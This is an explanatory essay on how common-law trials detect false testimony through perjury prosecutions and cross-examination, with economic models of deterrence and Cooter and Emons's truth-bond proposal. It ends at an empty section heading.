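# Perjury penalties and cross-examination: how trials detect false testimony only some of the time

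## How trials try to expose false testimony

The factfinder, meaning the judge, jury or arbitrator who decides what happened in a case, did not see the events and has to rely heavily on witnesses, some of whom have reasons to lie. Courts in the common-law tradition, which began in England and spread to the United States and many other countries, use two main devices against false testimony. The first is the crime of perjury, for which a lying witness can go to prison, and the second is cross-examination, the questioning of a witness by the side that did not call that witness. Both work only some of the time. Prosecutors seldom charge perjury, and a skilled questioner can catch a liar but can also make an honest witness look dishonest.

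In *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, Cooter and Emons (2000) describe an employee who testifies in a lawsuit over a cartel, a secret agreement among rival firms not to compete. A lawyer asks him whether his boss was at the cartel's secret meeting. Suppose the boss was there and the employee saw him. The employee is not a party to the suit, but he has an indirect material interest in it, since trouble for his boss may mean trouble for him. A pedestrian who saw two strangers' cars collide has no such interest.

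The employee can shade the truth by denying that his boss attended or by claiming to be unsure when he is certain. Cooter and Emons count both as slanted testimony, meaning testimony that misstates either what the witness observed or how sure he is of it. Feigning doubt is safer for him, because a prosecutor will find it harder to prove that he remembered than to prove that his boss was in the room.

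### From the oath to the verdict

The employee first swears or affirms that he will tell the truth. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which govern trials in American federal courts, require wording "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". The oath also exposes him to a perjury charge if he lies, since a false statement made without an oath or some equivalent is not perjury. If either side asks, the judge must keep other witnesses out of the courtroom so that they cannot fit their accounts to the employee's. The judge cannot use that rule to remove the parties, so a boss who is a defendant may be sitting a few metres away while his employee testifies about him.

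Suppose the defence calls the employee. Its lawyer questions him first, in direct examination, and generally may not ask leading questions, which suggest their own answers. The employee says that his boss was not at the meeting.

The plaintiff's lawyer then cross-examines the employee. She may now normally ask leading questions ("You shared a taxi to the hotel with him, didn't you?"), though they should keep to the subjects of the direct examination and to his credibility. She looks for contradictions within his account, or between it and other witnesses' testimony. She may ask about past conduct that bears on his truthfulness, but if he denies it, she generally cannot bring in outside evidence of it unless the matter is a criminal conviction. She may also confront him with something he said earlier without first showing him the statement.

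A witness's earlier statements recently became stronger evidence in federal trials. Until this month, if the employee had told a colleague over lunch that the boss was at the meeting, a federal jury could generally use the remark only to judge whether to believe him, not as proof that the boss attended. A rule change that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April, in force since 1 December, lets the jury treat it as proof, although judges can still exclude it if, for instance, it would unfairly prejudice the jury. The committee that drafted the change reasoned that the speaker is now in court, under oath, where the other side can question him about the remark and the jury can watch him explain it away. Its case for the new rule therefore depends on cross-examination being effective.

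De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) describe the main goal of cross-examination as undermining a witness's testimony, although John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, ranked it above every other legal means of discovering truth. If the employee contradicts himself about the taxi, the jury has less reason to believe that the boss stayed away, but it does not yet have much reason to believe that he attended. For that, the plaintiff needs other evidence, such as a hotel bill or testimony from another guest.

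The defence lawyer may then question the employee again, in what is called redirect examination, to repair the damage from cross-examination. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, point out that a careful cross-examiner stops before the "one question too many", which would let the witness explain his answers in full. On redirect, the defence lawyer can ask that question, and the employee might explain that the taxi ride was on another day. This can restore an honest witness's credibility, but it can also help a liar with a good enough story.

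The factfinder decides who wins the lawsuit but does not formally decide whether the employee lied. A jury that finds for the plaintiff may have disbelieved the employee, thought he was honestly mistaken, or decided the case on documents and hardly considered his testimony.

### The crime of perjury

Only a separate prosecution can establish that the employee committed a crime. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state legislatures, defines perjury in section 241.1. As Cooter and Emons quote it, a person commits perjury by making a false statement under oath or equivalent affirmation in any official proceeding, "when the statement is material and he does not believe it to be true". The prosecutor must prove each of these elements.

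A statement is material under the Code if it could have affected the course or outcome of the proceeding, as Open Textbooks' *Materiality Requirement* (2015) explains. In a cartel case, testimony about whether the boss was at the meeting is clearly material, while testimony about the colour of the hotel curtains ordinarily would not be. Federal courts ask whether a statement had a natural tendency to influence the decision-maker, or was capable of doing so. Prosecutors can prove perjury without showing that the statement influenced anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury*.

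If the trial is in a federal court, two federal statutes cover the employee's testimony. Section 1621 of title 18 of the U.S. Code applies wherever federal law authorises an oath, and it punishes a witness who "willfully" states something material that he does not believe to be true. Section 1623 applies only to proceedings before, or connected with, federal courts and grand juries (the panels that decide whether to bring serious charges). It requires the prosecutor to show that the witness "knowingly" made a false material declaration, which the Congressional Research Service (2014) describes as the less demanding standard. The maximum prison term is five years under both statutes, or ten under section 1623 if the proceedings involve the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which handles national-security surveillance.

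Section 1623 also makes falsity easier to prove. Prosecutions under section 1621 still follow the two-witness rule, under which one person's uncorroborated word is not enough to prove a statement false. Section 1623 drops that requirement. It also covers a witness who contradicts himself under oath. If the employee told a grand jury that his boss attended and then told the trial jury that he did not, the prosecutor need not prove which statement was false, as long as both were material and one must be false. The employee can defend himself by showing that he believed each statement when he made it.

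Under subsection (d) of section 1623, the U.S. Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court* provision, a witness who admits in the same continuous proceeding that his statement was false can bar a prosecution under that section. The admission must come while the lie "has not substantially affected the proceeding, or it has not become manifest" that the lie has been or will be exposed. Courts disagree about how to read the "or". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, an archived guide for prosecutors, cites several federal appeals courts that read it as "and", so that the witness must meet both conditions. It cites one, the Eighth Circuit, that accepts either.

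If the employee returns the next morning and plainly admits that his boss was at the meeting, before anyone has acted on his denial or found him out, he is safe from a section 1623 charge everywhere. If he waits until the cross-examiner produces a photograph, most of those courts would hold that he is too late, though in the Eighth Circuit he could still argue that the lie had not yet affected the trial. Offering to "clarify" his testimony is not enough in either case. Under section 1621, a correction is not a complete defence and matters only as evidence of whether he meant to lie.

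### A false statement, an exposed one and a punished one

The employee's denial can be false, exposed or punished, and these are easy to confuse. It is false as soon as he makes it, even if nobody ever finds out. It is exposed if someone shows during the trial that it is false, perhaps because he gives way under questioning or the boss admits to having been there. It is punished if a court later imposes a formal sanction on him for it. The exposure probability, *d*, is the chance that a false statement is exposed at trial, and the sanction probability, *r*, is the chance that it is later formally punished.

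These chances can differ widely. If *d* is 40% and *r* is 1%, then out of 100 false statements, cross-examiners and other witnesses expose 40, and one speaker is punished. These figures are invented, but such a gap is plausible. TRAC Reports, in *False declarations before grand jury or court*, counted two federal prosecutions under section 1623 in fiscal year 2026 up to March. The other 39 exposed witnesses may still face consequences. Their side may lose the case, and Cooter and Emons note that a poor performance under cross-examination can damage a witness's reputation, especially if the judge rebukes him. But American and English law usually prevents people harmed by false testimony from suing the witness for damages.

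Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. In a civil case, the jury only has to find the plaintiff's version more likely than not. A perjury conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, including of what the employee believed. The definition of falsity is also strict. Suppose the employee is asked whether his boss was at the meeting and answers, "He was in Chicago that week." That is true, but the boss flew back for the meeting. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), Chief Justice Burger held for a unanimous Supreme Court that an answer of this kind is not perjury under section 1621, even if the witness means to mislead. The questioner must notice that the witness has not answered and ask again more precisely. Perjury law therefore depends on cross-examination, because without that second question there may be no false statement to prosecute.

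A lie can also come to light only after the trial. Cooter and Emons describe a mother who names the wrong man in a paternity suit. Advances in biology may contradict her years later. An honest witness can also suffer much of what an exposed liar suffers if the factfinder wrongly concludes that he lied.

### Counting the mistakes

Fluet and Lanzi describe the accuracy of cross-examination with two rates from statistical testing. The true-positive rate, β, is the share of deceitful witnesses who fail cross-examination, and the false-positive rate, α, is the share of honest witnesses who fail it. In their model, deceitful witnesses withhold unfavourable evidence and cannot lie outright, but the arithmetic is the same for witnesses who lie.

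Suppose 20 of 100 witnesses are deceitful and 80 are honest. If cross-examination trips up 60% of deceitful witnesses (β) and 15% of honest ones (α), it will trip up 12 of each. It is four times as likely to trip up a given deceitful witness as a given honest one, yet half of the witnesses who fail are honest, because honest witnesses outnumber deceitful ones four to one. With 60 deceitful witnesses and 40 honest ones, cross-examination would trip up 36 deceitful witnesses and only 6 honest ones at the same rates.

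If redirect examination in the original group restored the credibility of 8 of the 12 honest witnesses who failed and 3 of the 12 deceitful ones, the false-positive rate would fall to 5% and the true-positive rate to 45%. The table assumes a factfinder who believes everyone when there is no cross-examination, and otherwise disbelieves exactly those who fail.

| Procedure | Deceitful witnesses believed | Honest witnesses disbelieved | Total mistakes |
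|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cross-examination only | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 11 | 4 | 15 |

With these numbers, cross-examination alone changes who suffers from the mistakes without reducing how many there are. If redirect instead restored the credibility of 8 of the liars and only 3 of the honest witnesses, the total number of mistakes would rise to 25. Nobody can fill in such a table for a real trial, because nobody knows for certain which witnesses are lying.

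### Who asks the questions

Both rates depend partly on who asks the questions. In a common-law trial, the parties' lawyers lead the questioning, and each wants to win. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the cross-examiner chooses the line of questioning that makes the witness most likely to fail, provided the factfinder would still take the failure seriously. As a result, some honest witnesses fail. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing a partisan role skews how legal actors interpret the evidence, so the plaintiff's lawyer may sincerely mistake a nervous employee for a liar.

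Elsewhere, the judge does most of the questioning. She has no client, so she has no reason to avoid a question whose answer might hurt one side. She can ask the employee about the taxi and then let him explain. But she may have less reason than an opponent to look for weaknesses in his story, and she has interests of her own. In another of Cooter and Emons's examples, a court-appointed expert knows that the judge wants a quick trial, so the expert can improve her own chances of future work by claiming more certainty than she has.

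Many procedures fall in between. Fluet and Lanzi mention systems in which the opposing lawyer cross-examines but the judge takes over redirect, and tribunals that restrict partisan questioning or do without it. During the American dispute over sexual-assault hearings at colleges, one proposal was for the accused student to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask only the most useful ones. Even an ordinary federal judge may question any witness and should protect witnesses from harassment.

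Law and economics scholars disagree about what such unreliable methods achieve. On one view, the threat of exposure and punishment keeps witnesses honest even if courts seldom carry it out. Cooter and Emons think that threat is too weak, and propose that courts sanction testimony that later proves inaccurate, without having to show that the witness lied. Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination improves decisions only under certain conditions, the most important being that someone has a chance to repair the damage it does to honest witnesses. A more modest view is that courts don't need to catch or punish most liars, as long as lying takes more effort than telling the truth.

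## The view that the threat of exposure and punishment keeps witnesses honest

The economic case for deterrence treats perjury like theft or pollution. A person considering an offence compares what he would gain with the punishment he risks, and goes ahead if the gain is larger. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham reasoned this way in 1789. Becker (1974) gave the idea its modern form in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Becker formalised the problem and included the choice of how hard the state should try to catch offenders, which Bentham had left out.

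The offender in this model responds to the expected sanction, which is the probability of a punishment multiplied by its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $500,000 counts as a loss of $500. This assumes he is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about the average outcome. Someone who dislikes gambling with large sums will fear the same threat more.

### The witness's choice

A lying witness faces one threat during the trial and another after it. Take the employee who is thinking of denying that his boss was at the cartel meeting. If the lie succeeds, he gains *g*, perhaps in the form of a promotion. With probability *d*, someone exposes the lie at trial. He then gets none of the gain and suffers a loss *L*, for instance to his reputation. There is also a probability *r* that a court later punishes him with a sanction *S*. If telling the truth brings him nothing either way, lying brings him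 (1 − *d*)*g* − *dL* − *rS* on average, so it pays if

(1 − *d*)*g* > *dL* + *rS*.

Lying therefore stops paying once *d* reaches (*g* − *rS*)/(*g* + *L*).

In an example with invented figures, the promotion is worth $100,000 to the employee, exposure would cost him $50,000, and a perjury conviction would be as bad for him as losing $500,000. Courts punish one false statement in 1,000. Lying then stops paying when the chance of exposure reaches 66.3%. If prosecutors never charged anyone with perjury, the figure would be 66.7%. At this level of enforcement, perjury law makes almost no difference to the employee's decision, and any deterrence comes mainly from the risk of giving himself away in front of the jury.

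The table shows how the result changes as punishment becomes more likely. It also covers two other witnesses with the same *g* and *S*, one who would lose nothing from exposure at trial and a professional expert who would lose $400,000 of future work.

| Chance of formal punishment (*r*) | Witness with nothing to lose at trial | Employee | Professional expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
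| 0.1% | 99.5% | 66.3% | 19.9% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 19.0% |
| 5% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Exposure probability at which lying stops paying*

Raising the chance of conviction from 0.1% to 1% would lower the employee's figure by only three percentage points. If the chance were 20%, the expected sanction would equal the whole gain, and he should tell the truth even if he is sure that his lie would survive the trial. The formula treats the two threats as separate, but in practice a prosecutor will find it easier to charge someone whose lie has already come out in court. If courts punished one in 100 exposed lies and no others, the employee's figure would be 64.5%.

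### Lies that nobody tells

Most of the deterrence in this example comes from exposure at trial, so the case for deterrence depends heavily on cross-examination. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, argues that critics undervalue cross-examination because they overlook its deterrent effect. He writes, "Because cross-examination can destroy a witness's credibility, it rarely does so in practice". A lawyer will not call a witness whom the other side could discredit, or will get the witness to admit the damaging facts during direct examination. Posner, then the chief judge of a federal appeals court, does not say that deterrence is the main benefit of cross-examination.

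If he is right, the lies that reach the courtroom are a misleading sample. Suppose 100 people are in the employee's position. Seventy are poor liars, whom a cross-examiner would expose 80% of the time, and 30 are good liars, whom she would expose 20% of the time. According to the formula, the poor liars should tell the truth or stay away. The good liars testify falsely, and the cross-examiner exposes six of them. Someone watching these trials would conclude that cross-examination exposes only a fifth of liars, though it would have exposed 62 of the 100 if they had all lied.

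Konrad, Lohse and Qari, in *Deception Detection and the Role of Self-Selection*, found this kind of selection in a tax experiment. Participants could under-report to the tax authority, knowing they might be audited and fined, and only those who were good at deceiving took the risk. Students who later watched videos of the participants detected deception significantly less than half of the time, and they did even worse where the pressure that deterred poor liars was stronger.

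However, exposure would also be rare if cross-examination frightened nobody and caught few liars. Telling deterrence from poor detection would require knowing what witnesses would have said without the threat. Some of the people who stay away would also have told the truth. A truthful witness with an old fraud conviction may be as easy to discredit as a liar, and if the lawyer doesn't call him, the jury loses true testimony.

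Posner's discussion of criminal punishment offers a way to account for such mistakes. The law's deterrent effect depends on (*p*<sub>g</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>)*S*, where *p*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of punishment for a guilty person and *p*<sub>i</sub> the probability for an innocent one. If the two were equal, nobody would gain anything by staying innocent. The same subtraction applies to cross-examination. If honest witnesses fail it 15% of the time and lose $50,000 each time, telling the truth also carries a risk of loss, and the exposure probability needed to deter the employee rises from 66.3% to 71.3%.

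Catching liars still affects his decision more than sparing honest witnesses does. Each extra percentage point in the chance of exposure costs a liar $1,500 on average, because he loses both the gain and his reputation, while each extra point in the chance of a false alarm costs an honest witness only $500. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) reaches a similar result for a listener with an imperfect lie detector: a high true-positive rate encourages honesty more than a low false-positive rate does. But a court also cares about reaching the right verdict, so it cannot choose its methods only by how well they deter lying.

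### The defence of rare prosecution

Prosecutors could strengthen the threat by charging more people. One possible reason they charge so few is that a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of punishment. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection, which deters a risk-neutral person as much as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. Both amount to an expected fine of $1,000, but the larger fine lets the state spend less on catching people. The paper also shows that the best policy usually leaves some offences undeterred, because preventing the last few would cost more than it is worth. A well-designed system can therefore leave some perjury unpunished.

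Another answer is that frequent prosecution would frighten honest witnesses. The pedestrian who saw the car crash gains nothing from testifying. She may misremember the colour of the traffic light, and a prosecutor may take her mistake for a lie. If a conviction would be as bad for her as losing $500,000, even a 1-in-1,000 risk of one costs her $500 on average. She can avoid that risk by telling the police she saw nothing. In the *Bronston* case, Chief Justice Burger cited a history of perjury law, according to which the overriding concern when perjury first became a common-law crime was to avoid penalties so harsh that witnesses would not come forward.

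These two defences do not fit together easily, because the pedestrian also multiplies the probability of punishment by its size. If prosecutors halve the number of charges and judges double the sentences, the expected sanction stays the same for both her and the liar. Fewer charges protect her only if prosecutors drop the doubtful cases first. Suppose that prosecutors who charge freely convict 50 of every 1,000 liars and 5 of every 1,000 honest witnesses, while prosecutors who bring only the clearest cases convict 10 liars and no honest witnesses. With sentences five times as harsh, the cautious prosecutors deter liars just as much without putting honest witnesses at risk. The strict legal definition of perjury pushes prosecutors towards such clear cases. But this defence works only if courts can make the sentences harsh enough.

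### Where the threat is weak

Courts often cannot make the penalty large enough to deter lying. If cross-examiners would expose 40% of lies like the employee's, the expected sanction would have to be $40,000 to make lying unprofitable. If courts punish one false statement in 1,000, the sanction itself would have to be as bad as losing $40 million, which is 80 times the figure in the example. A court cannot collect more in fines than a person owns, and the maximum prison term for federal perjury is normally five years.

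Lengthening the maximum sentence would deter perjury less than one might expect. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of brutal treatment and the stigma of having been imprisoned at all, and that people give less weight to years far in the future. If someone minds each year 20% less than the one before, a ten-year sentence is only about a third worse for him than a five-year one.

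Some witnesses have little to lose. As the table shows, a witness who would lose nothing from exposure should lie unless exposure is almost certain, even if courts punish one false statement in 1,000. A prisoner already serving a life sentence may be in this position, or a bankrupt defendant who expects to lose the case if he tells the truth. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about fines: if an offender's wealth is smaller than the harm he would cause, even a fine that takes all of it deters him too little.

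The calculation also depends on what the witness believes, which may be far from the truth. If the employee has read about a famous perjury trial and thinks that courts punish 5% of false statements, lying stops paying for him at an exposure probability of 50% instead of 66.3%. A few well-publicised prosecutions could then deter many people. Overconfidence weakens deterrence. If the real chance of exposure is 80% but he thinks his acting can reduce it to 50%, he will lie, even though lying will cost him $20,500 on average. Raising the real chance to 90% would not stop him unless he knew about the increase.

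A threat can also change which lie a witness tells. Suppose he has a 70% chance of exposure if he denies that his boss was at the meeting, but only a 20% chance if he claims not to remember. Feigned forgetfulness helps his boss less, so say it is worth $40,000 to the witness, and assume nobody would prosecute him for it. On average, the denial loses him $5,500 and the feigned forgetfulness gains him $22,000. *The Way People Lie in Markets* reports such a shift in experiments where people could build a reputation. They replaced lies that others could later detect with lies they could deny. Threats that deter flat denials may therefore lead more witnesses to claim they cannot remember.

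Finally, many people dislike lying even when they would get away with it. Suppose the employee would pay $30,000 to keep a clear conscience. Lying then stops benefiting him at an exposure probability of 46.3%, and his conscience counts for 60 times as much as his expected sanction for perjury. Such scruples help courts but make deterrence harder to prove, since much of witnesses' honesty may have nothing to do with the threat of punishment. Conscience does not make everyone truthful either. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models speakers who are averse to lying and finds that they almost always exaggerate anyway, by an amount that depends on how averse they are.

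### What to believe when some lies go undetected

A jury that knows how witnesses weigh these odds should trust some unexposed statements less than others. Several economists have studied what a listener should believe if she detects each lie with a fixed probability. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes a model by Dziuda and Salas (2018) in which the speaker always wants the listener to think as highly as possible of something. In this model, speakers with the worst facts lie and claim to have some of the best, while everyone else tells the truth.

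For example, suppose a plaintiff's expert testifies about the damage that a cartel caused. The true figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $100,000, and the expert wants the award to be as large as possible. The court detects half of all lies, never mistakes the truth for a lie, and awards its best estimate of the damage. One can then work out that experts will lie if the true figure is below $40,000, and that they will claim more than $60,000. The court should respond as follows:

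- If it detects a lie, it should award $20,000, the average true figure among liars.
- If the expert claims between $40,000 and $60,000, it should believe him.
- If he claims more than $60,000 and it detects no lie, it should award only $60,000.

In this example, a liar has an even chance of getting $20,000 or $60,000, which is $40,000 on average, so an expert whose true figure is $50,000 does better by telling the truth. He is deterred because a court that detected his lie would assume that the damage was much smaller than it is, even though liars face no fines or prison.

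The higher a claim is, the more the court should suspect it. Among claims that the court has not caught as lies, about half of those close to $100,000 are false, while almost none of those just above $60,000 are. This suspicion hurts the clients of honest experts with strong cases, since an expert whose true figure is $90,000 still gets his client only $60,000. Better detection would help them. If the court detected 80% of lies, only experts with true figures below $25,000 would lie, and the court could believe claims of up to $75,000. If it detected only 10%, nearly half of all experts would lie.

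Some witnesses want to mislead the court only to a limited degree. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, studies a speaker who wants the listener's estimate to be only somewhat above the truth. If this bias is small enough, complete honesty is possible even when the listener detects fewer than half of all lies. The listener encourages honesty by responding to a detected lie in a way that defeats its purpose. In Balbuzanov's example, a lawyer who catches a witness pretending to know little about a crime puts her on the stand and draws attention to her testimony. If the witness was pretending to know a lot, the lawyer plays down her testimony or does not call her.

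Better detection can undo this honesty. Balbuzanov finds that if speakers must make precise claims, complete honesty is possible at some middling detection rates and at 100%, but not just below 100%. When detection is nearly certain, a speaker can predict how the listener will respond to a lie, and some speakers will like that response or have nothing to lose from it. If speakers can make vague claims ("between five and ten people were there"), complete honesty is possible whenever the detection rate is high enough.

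In a real trial, the chance of detection depends on how much effort the cross-examiner chooses to put into checking a story. In Sadakane and Tam's own model, where checking takes effort, even in the listener's best outcome her whole gain comes from people who tell the truth because she might check, because what she learns from checking is worth only the effort it takes. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, assumes that the speaker does not know how much effort checking takes the listener, and finds that what she learns is then worth more than that effort on average. In both models, some people must keep lying, because if nobody lied, the listener would have no reason to check, and lying would become safe.

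*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) poses the most serious theoretical challenge to deterrence. In its model, the speaker commits in advance to how often he will lie, and the listener knows this. Suppose a consultant testifies for plaintiffs in 100 cases, of which 30 are sound, and courts accept his word as long as it is at least as likely to be true as false. If courts can't detect lies, he can support the 30 sound cases and lie in 30 of the others. If they detect 30% of lies, the testimony that survives becomes more trustworthy, so he can lie in about 43 cases. Courts catch him in 13 and believe him in the other 30, as many as before. Courts benefit only if they detect more than 57% of lies, because at that rate he is already lying in every unsound case and can't compensate by lying more.

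Ederer and Min find that their main results still hold if the speaker can commit only partly. But the model is a better fit for a consultant whose record courts can look up than for the employee, who testifies once and has no policy on lying that a jury could know about.

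## The view that courts should punish inaccurate testimony rather than proven lies

In most of these examples, formal punishment deters little because it is so unlikely. Cooter and Emons say it is unlikely because it requires proof of what the witness believed, and they propose dropping that requirement. A witness would have to pay if later evidence showed that his testimony was wrong, whether he lied or made an honest mistake. Lawyers call this strict liability. Many countries apply it to manufacturers, who must pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they were careful.

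### What is wrong with perjury law

Besides the difficulty of proving a lie, Cooter and Emons object that perjury law does not increase the sanction when the gain from lying is larger or punishment is less likely, as deterrence requires. They found that none of the grounds on which federal guidelines allow a longer sentence for perjury takes account of the chance that the lie would go unpunished. They acknowledge that much of the law also fails to make such adjustments. For example, a driver who ignores a stop sign pays the same fine on an empty road as in front of a police station.

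Perjury law also gives witnesses reasons to misstate how sure they are. If the truth helps a witness, he can exaggerate his certainty with almost no risk, because his account of the facts is correct. If a lie helps him, he can make it safer by feigning doubt, as the employee could. A neutral witness, such as the pedestrian who saw the car crash, has a slight reason to sound less sure than she is, since a court is more likely to mistake a confident error for perjury. This last distortion is probably small, because Cooter and Emons could not find a case in which prosecutors had charged a neutral witness.

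### A sanction for being wrong

Economists had worked on a related problem for decades. If a city taxes each resident according to how much he enjoys the park, every resident has a reason to say he hardly enjoys it. By the 1970s, economists were looking for rules under which people do best by telling the truth, even if they understand the rules perfectly. As Cooter and Emons tell the story, King Solomon had two women pull on a baby they both claimed, and declared the one who let go first to be the mother. His rule fails the economists' test because a false mother who understood it would have let go too.

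Their own proposal is a truth-revealing mechanism, a schedule of sanctions under which no witness gains by slanting testimony. The witness observes what they call a signal, which is either good or bad for her, and she is either certain of it or unsure. She then reports to the court what she observed and how sure she is, though the court never finds out how sure she really was. Evidence that confirms or contradicts her report may turn up during the trial or after it. If it contradicts her, she is sanctioned, and more heavily if she claimed to be certain.

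Cooter and Emons's numerical example applies to the mother in their paternity suit, who had relationships with a poor man and a rich man. She believes the poor man is the father but is unsure. Later evidence will show whether she is right, and the probability that she is right is 2/3. She gains most by naming the rich man with certainty, and she gains more by naming either man confidently than by giving a hesitant answer.

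| What she tells the court | Payoff | Sanction if contradicted | Chance of contradiction | Expected sanction | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich man, certain | 17 | 33 | 2/3 | 22 | −5 |
| Poor man, certain | 11 | 18 | 1/3 | 6 | 5 |
| Rich man, unsure | 7 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 5 |
| Poor man, unsure (the truth) | 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |

Without sanctions, she would swear that the rich man is the father. The sanctions make that lie worse for her than not testifying, and no other answer is better for her than the truth. Two false answers are exactly as good for her as the truth, so the court would have to raise the sanctions slightly to give her a reason to prefer honesty.

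A sanction of 18 would be enough to cancel her gain from the biggest lie, but the court needs 33 because of a different mother, who believes that the rich man is the father but is unsure. Later evidence will contradict her only a third of the time. If the sanction were 18, she would keep 11 on average by claiming to be certain, but only 6 by admitting her doubts. At 33, she gets 6 either way.

The court does not know which kind of mother is testifying, so one set of sanctions has to work for all of them. The next table applies the same sanctions to mothers with other beliefs, assuming that when a mother is certain, later evidence confirms her testimony 90% of the time.

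| What the mother believes | Net payoff from the truth | Net payoff from her best lie |
|---|---|---|
| Poor man, unsure | 5 | 5 |
| Rich man, unsure | 6 | 6 |
| Poor man, certain | 9.2 | 5 |
| Rich man, certain | 13.7 | 6.7 |

Emons and Cooter (2003), in *Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, stress that the court only has to find the testimony incorrect, not dishonest. If sanctions instead required proof of a lie, and prosecutors could provide it in only one of every 20 cases in which evidence contradicted a witness, the sanction for a confident lie in the example would have to be 660 instead of 33 to deter her equally.

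The employee in the cartel case is harder to deal with. If he has to admit that his boss was at the meeting, he would rather sound unsure, because a hesitant admission does the boss less damage. Suppose a confident admission is worth 5 to him and a hesitant one 7. He saw his boss clearly, so later evidence would contradict him only one time in ten. The sanction for a hesitant admission that proves wrong would have to be 20 to cancel the advantage of feigning doubt. But a colleague who really is unsure, and whom later evidence would contradict one time in three, would lose 6.7 on average to that sanction if she admitted her doubt, so she would do better to feign certainty. Adding a sanction for confident mistakes does not help, because the sanction for hesitant ones would then have to rise by at least as much.

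Cooter and Emons acknowledge that their simple mechanism fails in such cases, and refer to a technical fix. In this example, the court could get honest answers from both witnesses by dropping the sanction for hesitant admissions, paying 3 for a confident admission that proves right, and charging 3 for one that proves wrong. The boss's lawyer would surely object to the court paying witnesses for confident testimony against her client. The simple mechanism's failure is awkward for the proposal, because one of the main complaints against perjury law was that witnesses could feign doubt.

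### Truth bonds

To set these sanctions, a judge would need to know what each witness stood to gain and how likely later evidence was to contradict him. Cooter and Emons would rather leave this to the two sides in the lawsuit. The opposing side would ask the witness to post a truth bond, which is money it would collect if later evidence contradicted his testimony.

Suppose the mother testifies, truthfully, that she thinks the rich man is the father but is unsure. The rich man's lawyer suspects she believes the poor man is the father, and asks to pause the trial to negotiate a bond. She offers a bond of 2, he demands 4, and they settle on 3, as in the table. The rich man pays 1 for the bond, which is what it is worth if she has a one-in-three chance of losing it.

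The price goes to the court or some other third party. If it went to the witness, it would refund some or all of what the bond costs her and so weaken the threat. A mother who believed that the poor man was the father could then hesitantly name the rich man, lose 2 on average, receive 1 and end up with 6, which is more than she would get by telling the truth. But Cooter and Emons admit they have not solved a problem with paying the court. Once she has testified, both sides would be better off making a private deal that leaves the court out. If she expects such a deal, the threat of having to post a full bond no longer keeps her honest.

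The rich man also has a reason to demand too large a bond, since it might frighten her into slanting her testimony in his favour. The court could let her refuse, with the judge giving her testimony less weight only if the request was reasonable. Or the judge could approve each bond, as judges do with bail, and accept only the smallest one that would keep her honest. Either way, the judge would need much of the information that bonds were meant to make unnecessary.

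In many cases nobody would post a bond. In the example, a mother who believes the poor man is the father and hesitantly says so owes nothing. She tells the truth because the rich man would demand a bond if she named him.

Experiments on social media suggest that a financial stake in accuracy can make people more careful. *Truth warrants* (2025), a dissertation, reports three large studies in which users could choose to take financial responsibility for the truth of what they shared. The option improved the quality of the news they shared and made them less inclined to share false stories when doing so was rewarding and nobody held them accountable. This is only indirect evidence about witnesses. Someone who shares a news story usually has much less to gain from a falsehood than a mother in a paternity suit, and can decline the stake without a judge holding it against them.

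### Fewer witnesses, better testimony

A witness whose honest account would hurt him would rather slant his testimony than stay away, and would rather stay away than tell the truth. Under perjury law, he can usually give slanted testimony. Under a truth-revealing mechanism, slanting no longer benefits him, so he stays away unless the court can compel him to testify. Cooter and Emons therefore expect courts to face a trade-off between the quantity and quality of testimony.

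Emons (2001), in *Perjury versus Truth-Revelation*, models this choice for a defendant who decides whether to present a witness. Under truth revelation, the defendant does not present witnesses with unfavourable news, so the court hears less testimony than under perjury rules, but the testimony is more informative. The journal version, *Perjury versus Truth Revelation* (2005), states only that the amount of testimony differs between the two systems. Both versions conclude that a court seeking precision prefers truth revelation, and that the defendant's chances of winning, assessed before the trial, are the same under both systems.

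An example with invented figures shows how the defendant's average chances can stay the same. Suppose each of 100 defendants has one witness. Fifty witnesses saw something helpful, which makes it 80% likely that the defendant is in the right, and 50 saw something harmful, which makes it 20% likely. If witnesses gain nothing by slanting their testimony, only the 50 helpful ones testify. The court infers that the silent witnesses saw something harmful, so it estimates the defendant's chance of being in the right correctly in every case. Under perjury rules, suppose 30 of the harmful witnesses also testify and slant their accounts. The court now hears 80 favourable accounts and knows that some are false, but not which ones, so it estimates a 57.5% chance in each of those cases and 20% in the other 20. The average estimate is 50% under both systems, but only the system that removes the gain from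 slanting separates all the strong cases from the weak ones.

This result depends on what the court can infer when no witness testifies. In the example, the court knows that every defendant has a witness, so silence means the witness's evidence is unfavorable. If we add 50 defendants who have no witness and are in the right half of the time, the court hears no testimony in 100 cases under the truth-revealing mechanism, and can only give each of those defendants a 35% chance of being in the right. The defendants who had no witness are then worse off because others did not call theirs.

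### Punishing honest mistakes

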